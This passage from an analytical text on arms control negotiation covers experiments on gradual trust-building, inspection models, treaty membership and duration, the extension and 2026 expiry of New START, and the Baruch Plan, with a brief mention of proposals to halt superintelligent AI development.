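### What laboratory experiments found

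Nikolov (2015), in *One Step at a Time*, registered an experiment with 256 people at Renmin University of China. In each round, each group member could contribute a fixed stake or nothing, and contributors profited only if the whole group contributed. Some groups played for high stakes in all twelve rounds. Others played for low stakes in the first six rounds and high stakes after that. In the third treatment, the stakes rose a little each round and reached the same high level in round seven.

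In the last round, 61 percent of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually were still cooperating fully, compared with 33 percent of those whose stakes had jumped and 17 percent of those whose stakes had started high. Six successful rounds at low stakes were therefore not enough to prepare groups for a sudden increase. When the researchers mixed everyone into new groups, people from the gradual treatment were at first 12 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others, but they became less willing when their new partners did not contribute.

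Nobody in this game could profit by cheating, because a person who held back while the others paid got no share of the return. The game therefore resembles a treaty that every government would keep if it were sure that the others would. Results are weaker in games where players can gain by cheating. In 2006 James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had pairs play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. They kept the total stakes constant and varied the split between the rounds. Pairs did best when the second round had the larger stake, but cooperation in that round was still low.

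Kartal and colleagues tested whether having the option to take small steps helps. A sender decided how far to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or keep the money. The game had no fixed end. The table gives the payoffs in the basic version.

| Sender's choice | Sender's payoff if the receiver returns the trust | Sender's payoff if the receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24 | 24 |
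| Low | 32 | 20 |
| Medium | 44 | 12 |
| High | 56 | 0 |

In a second version, senders could choose only no trust or high trust. Kartal and colleagues compared the two versions under four sets of conditions. The version with small steps produced higher total payoffs in only one, where some receivers were computers programmed always to default and the sender had relatively little to gain from trust. In that case, many senders with only the all-or-nothing choice were too cautious to trust anyone. Under the other conditions, most of them chose to trust, and the option of small steps made no difference or reduced total payoffs, because senders spent time testing receivers who would have cooperated anyway.

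Two other experiments also gave conflicting results. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports an online experiment in which people who had to rely on an agent earned more when the stakes started small than when the stakes were equal throughout. But Theo Offerman and Ailko van der Veen found in 2013 that once cooperation on a shared project had failed, a large immediate subsidy revived it better than a gradually rising one.

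Small steps seem most useful when the partner may well cheat and a betrayal would do a lot of damage. When the partner is probably reliable, they mostly cause delay. With a dangerous technology, delay also leaves most of the danger in place while the limits are still small, a harm that none of these experiments included.

### How much inspection a deal needs

Good inspections can make a small start unnecessary. In the first example, if inspectors catch a quarter of cheats before they do harm, the full deal has an expected gain of zero, since 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.75 × 2) = 0. If inspectors catch more, the government can sign the whole deal at once.

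Inspectors also see things they weren't sent to check, which makes inspections hard to agree on. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected side to attack. In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by arming as well. B can also choose whether to let inspectors in.

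Under the transparency condition, B must expect to lose by cheating:

δ(λ + (1 − λ)τ)S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects work that has not succeeded yet. S is the surplus from the deal, which B can lose if A detects the work. G is how much better off B is if it succeeds in arming than if A catches and punishes it, and k is the cost of a year's work.

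Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two states share benefits worth 100 points over time, at a discount factor of 0.9. Without a deal they end up in an arms race or a war that leaves A with 70 points and B with 20, so S is 10. B loses 1 point for each year of secret work, which has a 10 percent chance of success. Success would leave B with 80 points, so G is 60. The deal holds only if A has at least a 43 percent chance of detecting the work. If A has only a 20 percent chance of detecting it with satellites and spies, B has to admit inspectors for the deal to hold.

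To meet the security condition, the deal must give A at least as much as it could get by attacking with the help of what the inspectors have seen. B could get about 25 of the 100 points by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. It will not settle for less, so the deal can give A at most about 75. If an attack would bring A more than that, no division of the points satisfies both A and B.

Suppose every 10 percentage points of extra detection also makes an attack worth 1 point more to A and 1 point less to B. Inspections then work if the chance of detection is between 46 and 71 percent. The minimum is higher than 43 percent because attacking is a better alternative for A, so A has to receive more of the surplus, which leaves less to reward B for complying. If the same increase in detection changes the value of an attack by 2 points instead, A needs at least a 50 percent chance of detection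 and B cannot safely allow more than 46 percent, so no deal is possible even though both states would gain from one.

In this model, if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how much else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on building it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, but a government could assemble a bomb at almost any military base, so inspectors enforcing the second ban would need access to many more secrets. The 2015 agreement with Iran followed this pattern, with inspectors monitoring nuclear plants closely and military sites much less.

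### The cases

Coe and Vaynman tested the two conditions on negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could outsiders detect cheating? | What inspections might expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | None needed | Limits without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No | Weak defences | No agreement |
| Nuclear freeze talks, 1964 | Not well enough | Military secrets | No agreement |
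| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | None needed | Limits without inspectors |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Secrets at any missile site | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Little, under new procedures | A ban with inspectors |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No lasting deal, then war |

Battleships took years to build, in yards that spies and reporters could watch. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. British officials did not want inspectors because they were afraid that France would discover the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

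In the missile talks of the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, negotiators limited permanent monitoring to one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

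Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting him. The United States was encouraging plots to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened the regime. Their conclusion assumes the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no such weapons.

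The theory fits these cases, but when governments dispute inspections, something else may be preventing a deal. Halperin says American governments used to demand inspections because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse, and Kieninger thinks Kissinger did the same over MIRVs. The 1987 treaty also depended on Gorbachev's decision to stop linking it to missile defence. The test-ban talks are similarly hard to interpret (see "Judge whether a first deal leads to a second").

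### Does this count against half-measures?

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman consider deals that let B work on new weapons in some periods but not others. They show that such a deal requires conditions at least as strict as those for a deal that allows no work at all.

B refrains from cheating only because it would lose its share of the surplus if A caught it. The surplus comes from avoiding the costs of arming and conflict, so it is largest when B never arms. Each period of permitted work reduces the surplus, so B has less to lose. In the numerical example, A needed a 43 percent chance of detection when the surplus was 10 points. If permitted work reduced the surplus to 7 points and nothing else changed, A would need a 66 percent chance.

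In this model, a deal that allows some arming is harder to enforce than one that allows none, even though it requires less of the two states. If they can sustain a deal with some arming, they can also sustain one with none, which would leave them more to share. Coe and Vaynman find similar results for inspections when they extend the model to let both states arm and inspect, but they do not repeat the argument about partial restraint there.

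The result depends on several assumptions, and real partial agreements often break them:

- **Arming is all or nothing.** The partial deals in the proof allow work in some periods. They do not set a cap above zero. Coe and Vaynman themselves point out that a cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much less.
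- **There is only one kind of weapon.** Real negotiators can limit the kinds they can see and leave out the rest. The warship treaties and SALT I were both partial in this way.
- **A can compensate B for complying.** If A has nothing suitable to offer, B may accept a partial limit and refuse a full one.
- **Each side knows what the other stands to gain.** The states in the model have nothing to learn about each other, so a first step cannot reveal whether a partner is reliable.
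- **The means of inspection stay the same.** A first agreement cannot give engineers time to develop a sensor like the one used in 1987. Monitoring can also become harder over time, as it does during a pause in AI development (see "Partial and comprehensive agreements on artificial intelligence").

The result is a good argument against a temporary ban on a weapon when inspectors could enforce a permanent one, but a weak argument against banning one type of missile and leaving another for later. A ban on one type of missile still has to pass the test for substitution, because the weapons that are easiest to count may not be the most dangerous.

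The case for starting small rests on doubt about the partner. If inspections would catch cheating quickly without exposing much else, a negotiator has little reason to begin with only part of the intended limit. Otherwise, small steps can reduce the loss from cheating while the two sides look for a better way to check.

Access for inspectors can also grow in steps. The inspected side also takes a risk, because its rival might use what the inspectors learn to plan an attack. It could first open one civilian plant with few secrets nearby, and admit inspectors to more sensitive places only if this causes no harm. But a patient rival can behave well at the first plant and wait for access to the places it most wants to see.

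## Settle who must join, how long the deal lasts and how it ends

Inspectors can check only the countries that have joined a deal, and only while it lasts. A negotiator therefore has to decide who must join, how long the deal should run and what happens when it ends.

### How many countries will join

A country that can free-ride on other countries' restraint has a reason to stay out of a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how large a group can hold together when no court can force anyone to join. In the simplest version of his model, all countries are alike, and restraint by any one helps them all equally.

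Suppose that when a member restrains itself, every country gains 1 point, including that member, but the member also loses 3.5 points. The members choose whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would not restrain themselves. Four members would each get 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the one that left would drop from 0.5 points to zero, so nobody leaves. In a group of five, each member gets 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4 because the other four continue. Four is therefore the only stable size.

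In a world of ten countries, this treaty produces 26 points, of which the six outsiders get 24. If all ten countries showed restraint, they would produce 65. The members could threaten to all quit if any country stays out, but nobody would believe them because they would lose too much by quitting. Even if governments always kept their promises, the problem would remain, because international law does not require them to make any.

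If each country loses 9.5 points through restraint instead of 3.5, all ten join, because the treaty collapses if even one stays out. But they gain only 5 points in total. In Barrett's model, a treaty can include nearly every country only when there is little to gain from it. Real treaties are larger than the example suggests. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 members. Many of these treaties may require little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because they avoid treaties that would need enforcing.

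Penalties for staying out can change the result. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders, unlike the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Suppose an outsider loses 0.4 points for each member that refuses to trade with it, and the members lose nothing. Once seven countries have joined, an eighth gets 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 points by staying out and 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 by joining, so it joins, and the last two follow. With only four, five or six members, an outsider still does better by staying out.

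Negotiators can get past that gap with a clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until seven countries have ratified it. Each of the seven then chooses between 3.5 points and nothing. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. That requirement was safer than the rule in the 1996 test ban treaty, which lets any one of 44 named countries keep the treaty from taking effect.

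Barrett's model assumes that countries are identical, which is a poor fit for weapons. The United States and Russia hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, so a treaty between two countries can cover most of the danger. A negotiator should name the few countries without which the deal would be pointless and require only a minimum number of the others to join.

### Begin with the committed, or with everyone?

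In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group that starts with the states keenest to cooperate, and admits others as they become willing, will end up with stricter commitments than a group open to all from the start. Suppose seven governments want to cut an activity by 60, 50, 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent. If all seven write the treaty by majority vote, they settle on 20 percent, whereas the first three voting alone would settle on 50. The others can join later, once cheaper methods or the disadvantages of staying out make a 50 percent cut acceptable to them.

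This works only if newcomers cannot vote to weaken the treaty, since four of the seven originally wanted a much smaller cut. It also assumes that the reluctant states do limited harm while outside. That may be true of a trade agreement, but the state least willing to limit a weapon may be the one most likely to use it.

### When only the cautious slow down

A limit that binds only careful states can help a reckless one get ahead. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if a cautious state develops it first and a 40 percent chance if a reckless state does. If the cautious state has a 70 percent chance of being first and the reckless state has a 30 percent chance, the overall danger is 7 + 12 = 19 percent. If the cautious state slows down alone and its chance of being first falls to 30 percent, the danger from its rival alone is 28 percent. The delay therefore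 raises the overall danger even if the cautious state uses it to remove its own risk. Even with that risk removed, the cautious state would need to keep at least a 53 percent chance of being first for the delay to reduce the overall danger.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges this danger in defending its proposal for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Its main remedy is to deny outsiders the chips they would need. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and the chips outsiders already own will wear out. Members would also let newcomers use their computing clusters and ban imports of AI services from countries that stay out. Citizens and companies of member states could not fund, teach or carry out the banned research anywhere. A member that wanted to leave would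 first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy a prohibited project.

All of this depends on both the United States and China joining, as the team accepts. The precedents it cites are also less encouraging than it suggests. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and the pressure on Iran ended in war.

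A milder remedy is to let members exceed their limits if an outsider builds too much. Article 21 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave this right to Britain, Japan and the United States, which were worried about the navies that had not accepted the cruiser limits. Such a clause makes it easier to sign without waiting for everyone, but one outsider's building can release every member at once.

### How long should the deal last?

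A short deal limits the damage from a bad bargain, but it can discourage the investments that would make a better one possible. Harstad models countries that can agree on how much they pollute but not on how much they invest in clean technology. A country with more clean technology can cut pollution more cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next round of negotiations. If the next round is close, the country has little reason to invest.

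Suppose a country can spend 6 points on a substitute for a dangerous activity and then save 2 points a year, but when the deal expires, the other parties will demand a tighter limit that uses up the saving. Ignoring discounting, the country invests only if the deal lasts more than three years. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

The same problem can help recruit members. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for that country to return, because they do not want to lock in a weak agreement for long. Investment falls in the meantime, which hurts the absent country. Under some conditions, this threat supports a much larger group than in Barrett's model. Harstad therefore advises leaving the agreement's length open until it is clear who has joined.

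This only partly applies to arms control. A short deal may discourage spending on safer substitutes or better monitoring, but it can encourage spending on weapons, because each side wants a stronger fallback if talks reopen and fail.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains that governments accept fixed terms anyway as insurance, because they can't be sure how a treaty's benefits will be divided in future. In a 2005 study of a random sample of agreements on security, economics, the environment and human rights, she found that states use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less when renegotiating is difficult.

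For example, suppose a limit is worth 10 points a year to each of two states. In five years, a new technology will make it worth 25 to one and −5 to the other, and nobody knows which. The average is still 10, but a state that gives losses twice the weight of gains values the later years at only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points a year. It would give up as much as 2.5 points a year for a five-year term that let the two sides divide the gains again. If each state would lose more than that by renegotiating, a permanent treaty is better.

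In an earlier paper, Koremenos used the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Several states without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them forever before they knew how the treaty would work, so the negotiators gave it a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it. Because the term was fixed, the states without nuclear weapons could trade their support for an extension for a promise of a test ban when the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995.

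### Choosing how it ends

A treaty can easily combine the main options, such as a fixed term, a review halfway through and a rule for what applies if the parties can't agree on a replacement.

| Choice | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Lets the parties adjust to change and gives them a deadline | Limits can lapse while talks are stuck |
| Automatic renewal unless a party objects | Limits survive neglect and deadlock | Creates little pressure for a better deal |
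| Review dates without expiry | New evidence can lead to changes without putting existing limits at risk | A party content with the old terms can block changes |
| Reversible steps | A party loses less if the other side cheats | Both sides can break out quickly |
| Irreversible steps | Remove a danger for good and show commitment | A party cannot recover them if the rest of the deal never comes |
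| Old limits continue for a set time if talks fail | Avoids a sudden end to all restraint | The side that prefers the old limits can stall |

The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea renews itself every three years unless one side gives notice. Automatic renewal suits a deal whose benefits change little. Limits on weapons numbers can go out of date, so an expiry date with a grace period usually suits them better. The five-year Interim Agreement of 1972 had no grace period, but when it ran out in 1977 both governments announced they would keep observing it while they finished SALT II.

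Each side's concession should be about as easy to reverse as the other's. If one side destroys missiles and the other only suspends sanctions, the first side will be worse off than before when the deal collapses. The parties can avoid this by making both concessions reversible, or by automatically restoring what the injured side gave up, as the 2015 Iran agreement did with its procedure for reimposing sanctions.

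### New START and the fight over its extension

New START, the strategic arms treaty that the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, shows how important an expiry date can be. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports that neither could have more than 800 launchers in total. The two sides exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has more, and it did not include China. It was due to expire in February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it by up to five years.

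In December 2019 President Vladimir Putin offered to extend New START for the full five years without conditions. The Trump administration wanted something in return, and the Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2021) describes how the administration reduced its demands. Marshall Billingslea, the American negotiator, first suggested there would be no extension unless China joined the talks. After China refused, he asked Russia to press China to join, and Russia declined. Russian officials argued that a wider treaty should include Britain and France, but the United States rejected that idea.

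By August 2020, Billingslea was asking for a political framework for a new treaty that would count all nuclear warheads, strengthen verification and leave China a way to join later. He said the United States might demand more after the November election. He also said that if Russia refused, the United States would let the existing treaty lapse and quickly add warheads.

In October he proposed a one-year extension and a one-year freeze on all warheads. On 20 October Russia said it would accept the freeze if the United States added no conditions. But the United States insisted on verification, including detailed definitions of a warhead, a declaration of each side's stockpile and a plan for checking the freeze (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*). Russia wanted to extend the treaty first and discuss verification afterwards, and the talks stalled.

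Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed to the full five years with no conditions. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

Critics thought Biden had wasted an opportunity. Billingslea said the decision "abandons all the leverage one has with the Russians". The Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said Biden "gave it up for free", as quoted by CSBA, a defence research centre in Washington. Some Democrats had also wanted to keep some leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Victoria Nuland, who later became a senior State Department official, had recommended extending the treaty by only a year or two, to get Russia to negotiate on other issues.

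Russia's behaviour gave the critics some support. In January 2021 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the warhead freeze had been part of a package with the one-year extension and that there was now "no reason to return" to it.

Even so, withholding an extension gives leverage only if the other side wants it more, or if the side withholding it can convincingly threaten to do without it. Russia behaved as though neither was true. The Carnegie Endowment blames the failure on unrealistic conditions. The United States' demand that China join was especially weak because Russia could not deliver it.

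A deadline also puts the existing limits at risk. Suppose those limits are worth 10 points and a wider deal that replaced them would be worth 20. A long extension gives a 10 percent chance of the wider deal and otherwise keeps the existing limits, for an average of 11 points. With a short extension, the limits expire if talks fail, leaving 0 points. The short extension is better only if it raises the chance of the wider deal above 55 percent.

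The chance was probably never that high. A one-year extension would have expired in February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A two-year extension would have expired in February 2023, the same month Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. A shorter extension would most likely have ended the limits earlier.

The extension also achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Pentagon's spokesman had said that the United States needed the treaty's "intrusive inspection and notification tools", but inspections had stopped early in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* reports that officials were preparing to meet in the autumn of 2022 to plan the return of inspections when Putin ended contact.

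### The expiry in February 2026

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both keep to its main limits informally for another year. Trump said in October that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied. Kimball (2026) reports in *Trump on New START* that Trump told The New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement."

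Supporters of Putin's offer argued that it would give the United States a year to decide how to respond to China's build-up without also worrying about a larger Russian force. But the offer included no inspections, and Russia would keep its advantage in tactical weapons, which an American official called an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the treaty's limits for six more months while arms control talks resumed. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. On 11 February, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

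The limits were easy to reverse because they applied to deployed warheads, and both countries had more in storage. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, warned senators that if the United States began loading extra warheads onto its missiles, Russia could do the same faster. An American official pointed out in February that the United States could also add warheads.

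China remained the main obstacle to a replacement. It has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its force, while a freeze at present levels would commit China by treaty to a smaller arsenal than theirs. China says the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials kept calling for multilateral talks.

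A clause like the one in the 1930 naval treaty might have met part of the American concern. The United States and Russia could have kept their limits and agreed that either could reopen them if China deployed more than a stated number of warheads. But China discloses little about its forces, so the two governments might have disagreed about when it had passed that number.

### The position in early December 2026

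No treaty limits American or Russian strategic weapons. In *Садитесь, тройка!*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant noted in October that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries had no arms control treaty, no tacit arrangement and no talks on a new one. They still observe older agreements meant to prevent an accidental war, but these do not limit their arsenals.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Shenzhen. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but did not agree on any limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

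The next day Ryabkov told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China included. In Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, he repeated that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from everything else that affects strategic stability. Russia was therefore insisting that talks cover more issues, while the United States was insisting that they include more countries. On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, a Kremlin aide, said that the three foreign ministries would continue the work but had not yet planned any specific consultations.

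Smaller steps may be easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn each other before launching certain missiles. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China gave the United States voluntary notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept, because it is unlikely to reach 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. But this commitment could become unstable without formal verification.

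## Recognise when to refuse a partial deal

A government that turns down a partial deal can still bargain for a better one, but it remains exposed to the danger in the meantime. Negotiators can test each of the four common arguments for refusing before they reject a deal.

### Four arguments for holding out

Sometimes a partial limit does not reduce the danger, because the danger falls only once arsenals drop below some threshold. That is a good reason to refuse a deal only if the deal clearly stops short of the threshold. Suppose the danger is 4 percent a year while each side has more than 200 warheads and 1 percent once both have fewer. Cutting each side from 1,000 to 500 leaves the danger at 4 percent, so by the break-even rule the deal is worth signing only if it speeds up talks on a full settlement. But negotiators seldom know where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere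 between zero and 1,000, a cut to 500 has an even chance of getting below it, and the expected danger falls to 2.5 percent.

A partial deal may also legitimise the activities it allows, as critics of the 2013 deal with Iran said it did for low-level enrichment. Suppose foreign pressure has a 10 percent chance of stopping an activity, that stopping it would be worth 50 points, and that a deal tolerating the activity would end the pressure. Signing then gives up an expected 5 points, so the deal is worthwhile only if its limits are worth more than that. If nobody was likely to stop the activity anyway, signing gives up little.

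Another reason to refuse a partial deal is that the other side gets its benefits now in return for promises it may not keep. Suppose side 1 gives up 10 points at signing in return for a concession that is due in a year and worth 18 points to side 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, side 1 should refuse if it thinks the chance that side 2 will deliver is below about 62 percent. Before refusing, side 1 can work out what each side would hold if the deal stopped at each stage. If one side would be much worse off than before the deal, the two sides can often solve the problem by changing the order of the steps or splitting the concessions into instalments.

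Finally, a refusal may bring a better offer. Suppose the present offer is worth 10 points and a better one, worth 20, might come in three years. At the same discount factor, those 20 points are worth 14.6 today. If the first offer will still be available in three years, waiting makes sense when the better one has more than a 37 percent chance of arriving. If the first offer will disappear, the chance must be above 69 percent. Any danger in the meantime raises both figures. The negotiator also needs a reason to expect the other side to offer more later. A rival that is building the weapon during the wait will probably ask for more instead.

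### Why both sides hold out

Even when several possible deals would benefit both sides, each side may hold out for the one it prefers. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this in two stages. The sides first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each is tempted to cheat on it. A longer-lasting deal is easier to enforce because a side that cheats has more to lose. But its terms also matter for longer, so each side bargains harder, which delays agreement.

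The bargaining stage is a war of attrition. Each side prefers a different one of two possible deals, and neither gains anything until one gives in. In an example based on Fearon's numbers, a side gains 6 points a year from its preferred deal and 5 from the other. Getting its preferred deal is therefore worth an extra 1 point a year, or 10 points in total if the deal is permanent and the sides discount the future by 10 percent a year.

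A side that holds out loses the 5 points a year it could have by giving in. Holding out is worthwhile only if the other side's hazard rate of giving in is at least 50 percent a year, since half of 10 is 5. If both sides give in at that rate, they reach a deal after a year on average. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the average wait would be five years.

The table extends the example to deals that end on a fixed date and leave later terms open. In the last column, a side that cheats gains 13 points a year until the other side notices, then nothing for the rest of the deal.

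| The deal binds for | Value of winning the argument | Average delay | Time to catch a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 point | 1 month | 4 months |
| 5 years | 4 points | 4 months | 20 months |
| Permanently | 10 points | 12 months | 58 months |

A short interim deal is quicker to reach because neither side loses much by accepting the other's terms. But it needs better monitoring, and the already short time to catch a cheat shrinks as the end date approaches.

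The result depends on the sides having only two deals to choose from. If they can offer any compromise, they may agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model, unless each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. In Fearon's version with this uncertainty, the side that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and gets its preferred terms.

Fearon's model also helps explain why disputes over terms are so prominent in the historical record. Governments that expect cheating to ruin any deal have no reason to bargain seriously, so the serious talks that historians study are mostly ones where monitoring looked feasible.

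Fearon saw the early Cold War as a war of attrition. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called American military potential a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The Soviet Union eventually made large concessions, but only after more than thirty years, and by then the two countries had built tens of thousands of warheads.

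### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put the whole technology under an international authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Wu (1972) sets out its terms in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. The authority would own or control every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working.

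The plan was broad because the scientists and managers who drafted an earlier version thought a ban on bombs alone would fail. Most steps in producing atomic power are also steps towards a bomb, and the drafters did not believe inspectors could police plants that governments kept for themselves. Even under their plan, they thought a country that seized the authority's plants could have a threatening number of bombs in about a year.

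Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months. A system of control would follow, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Each government wanted the other to go first. The American sequence began with a survey of raw materials and ended with the United States giving up its bombs, and it set no dates. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could find out what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both at the start. Under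 the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to inspect the Soviet Union. Wu notes that the Soviet side accepted that the second agreement, on inspection, might never come.

The dispute over the veto mattered less than it seemed. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and others pointed out that the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which no veto could prevent. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, so it was hard for him to compromise.

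In December Baruch pressed for an immediate vote on the plan. Time's *Atomic Age* reports that most of the commission's members opposed this, and that he then made his first concession after months of inflexibility. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reports that he accepted a Canadian compromise on 20 December, and that the commission approved the plan in principle. Gromyko withdrew from the discussion. Ten days later the commission adopted its full report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the talks that November.

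### Was a smaller deal available in 1946?

The Soviet position did move a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives, shows that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In 1947 Soviet negotiators suggested that these bodies could take some decisions by majority vote. According to Wu, the Americans could have asked what the suggestion meant but did not, and asking would have moved the argument away from the Security Council veto.

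But Stalin probably did not want an agreement. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, since the plan also lacked firm support in Washington and relations between the two countries were worsening.

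More limited first steps were possible. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed starting with an exchange of basic science, then phasing in inspections, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. The United States could also have postponed its atomic tests at Bikini, which began in July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. Neither step would have stopped the Soviet programme, but the United States would have lost little by briefly pausing its tests, and the pause would have made its offer more believable.

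American officials were right to refuse Gromyko's terms, given what they knew. They had demobilised most of their army while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe, and they would have given up their bombs for a promise they could not check. Soviet leaders also had grounds for refusing Baruch's terms, because foreign inspectors could have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. This is the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

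The American refusal to adjust its plan is harder to defend. It rested partly on a belief that there was plenty of time. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, but Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A government that took the warning seriously would have had less reason to insist on every clause. The world's stock of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

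Governments later settled for the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes. The paper suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The same choice arises in proposals to ban superintelligence (see "Partial and comprehensive agreements on artificial intelligence").

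### North Korea's freeze, 1994 to 2002

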